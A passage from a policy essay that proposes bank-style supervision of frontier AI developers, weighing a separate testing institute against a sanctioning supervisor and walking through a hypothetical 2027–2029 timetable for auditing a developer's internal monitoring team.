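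A body with strong powers to obtain information can also hear candid accounts if it cannot punish. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, set up in 2023, can enter hospitals, demand documents and require people to answer questions. It does not assign blame, and the law stops it from disclosing most of what people tell it. Parliament could give the AI institute the same powers and restrictions. In 2025, however, a government review recommended moving the health body's work into the regulator that inspects hospitals, so a later government may well undo a similar separation between the AI institute and a regulator to save money.

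A separate supervisor would then have the power to impose sanctions and would employ the culture examiners. Testers would have to report any immediate danger to it at once, and any other serious flaw if the company had not fixed it within, say, 60 days. They would never reveal who had told them. The supervisor could demand test results directly from the company, so it would not need the testers' notes.

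Thomas would divide CAISI differently, moving the testing of new models into the new supervisor and leaving technical standards and international work where they are. That would speed up decisions, since an official deciding whether to block a model next week needs the testers close by. Keeping testers and supervisors apart would also cost more in a field with few specialists, and the testers might hold back a warning too long in order to keep the company's trust. Even so, the testers' conversations with engineers are worth protecting. If Congress puts testing and supervision in one agency, it should at least give them separate managers and files.

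Testers can lose this openness without gaining any powers. CAISI staff are reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). After the unexplained suspension of Fable 5 in June, a developer that shows CAISI a flaw has to consider that the news may reach officials who can suspend its own model too.

### The case against copying banks

The best argument against a bank-style supervisor is that a president who can dismiss its leaders at will could use its broad discretion to reward and punish a handful of politically important companies. Bank examiners' discretion is tolerable partly because their agencies have some independence from the president. People who make this argument prefer narrow duties, private verifiers and a government that steps in only when a catastrophe is near, which is roughly the approach of the original FRONTIER Act.

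This objection justifies limiting what a supervisor can do in response to a finding about culture. It is a weaker argument for private verifiers, who would have only about five customers and would want to be rehired. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the related point that, with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

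Critics can also point to failures of bank supervision, such as at Silicon Valley Bank, though supervisors there had found the problems and fixed deadlines would have made them act sooner. The lack of evidence that supervising culture prevents failures is harder to answer. Anyone who proposes examining culture at AI developers is asking legislators to accept a plausible but unproven method, and should accept a date for legislators to review whether it has found anything useful.

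A third complaint is that bank supervision moves too slowly for AI, but the bills are slow too. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay its biggest problem. Officials may need that long to write standards for testing models, but not to start reading release decisions and interviewing staff, so Congress could bring those powers into force much sooner. The original FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three of its rulemakings.

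### A timetable with a test at each stage

The timetable below is hypothetical. It assumes that Congress passes a statute on 1 January 2028, and that the power to examine takes effect after six months and most other provisions after 18. At each stage, readers can ask whether the developer can end the arrangement, choose its scope or ignore a finding.

| From | Basis | Can the developer end it? | Can it choose the scope? | Can it ignore a finding? |
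|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Audit contract under the accord | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April 2027 | Common terms for every company that signed | Yes, with six months' notice and published reasons | Only above a fixed minimum | It must reply in writing within 30 days, but may refuse |
| 1 October 2027 | The same terms in loans and government purchases | Yes, at a price | Only above the minimum | Only at a price |
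| 1 July 2028 | Statutory power to examine | No | No | Yes, unless the danger is immediate |
| 1 July 2029 | Full statute, with correction orders | No | No | No |

Suppose a developer forms its internal monitoring team in December 2026, as the accord requires, and has it report to the head of product. In February the auditor learns that the team has twice objected to giving staff a new model, and that neither objection reached the board committee. Under the first contract, the auditor sends a letter to the company's lawyers, who acknowledge it but take no action.

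In April the common terms take effect and the auditor repeats the finding, this time to the board committee. The company replies within 30 days that its reporting line is efficient and it won't change it. The auditor publishes that the company has refused to correct a governance finding. In October the company's lenders add the new terms to a $10 billion loan, including the half-point penalty for leaving a finding open. By Christmas the monitoring team reports to the chief executive.

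The contract has changed the organisation chart, which a lender can check. In July 2028 government examiners interview the team in private, and the law protects what team members say. The examiners learn that the head of product still writes the team's appraisals and that nobody has objected to anything since the reorganisation. They issue a finding, but they can't order the company to fix the problem until July 2029.

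Two clauses in the first contract would make the later stages easier. One would let the auditor give its findings and the company's replies to any future supervisor, so that the examiners in 2028 would know about the two objections. Without it, the company could call the auditor's work confidential, and the examiners would have to start again. The other clause would exclude interview notes from the transfer unless the interviewee agreed, because people who spoke to a private auditor in 2027 had not agreed to speak to the government.

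Any staged plan risks stopping at an early stage. Companies could point to the auditors they have hired and ask Congress to wait for results that have no due date. Legislators could guard against this by announcing in January what they would treat as failure, such as a signatory dismissing its auditor without explanation or not accepting the common terms by June. After any such failure, the committees responsible for the bills would call the signatory's chief executive to testify and take up the statute without waiting for the next stage.
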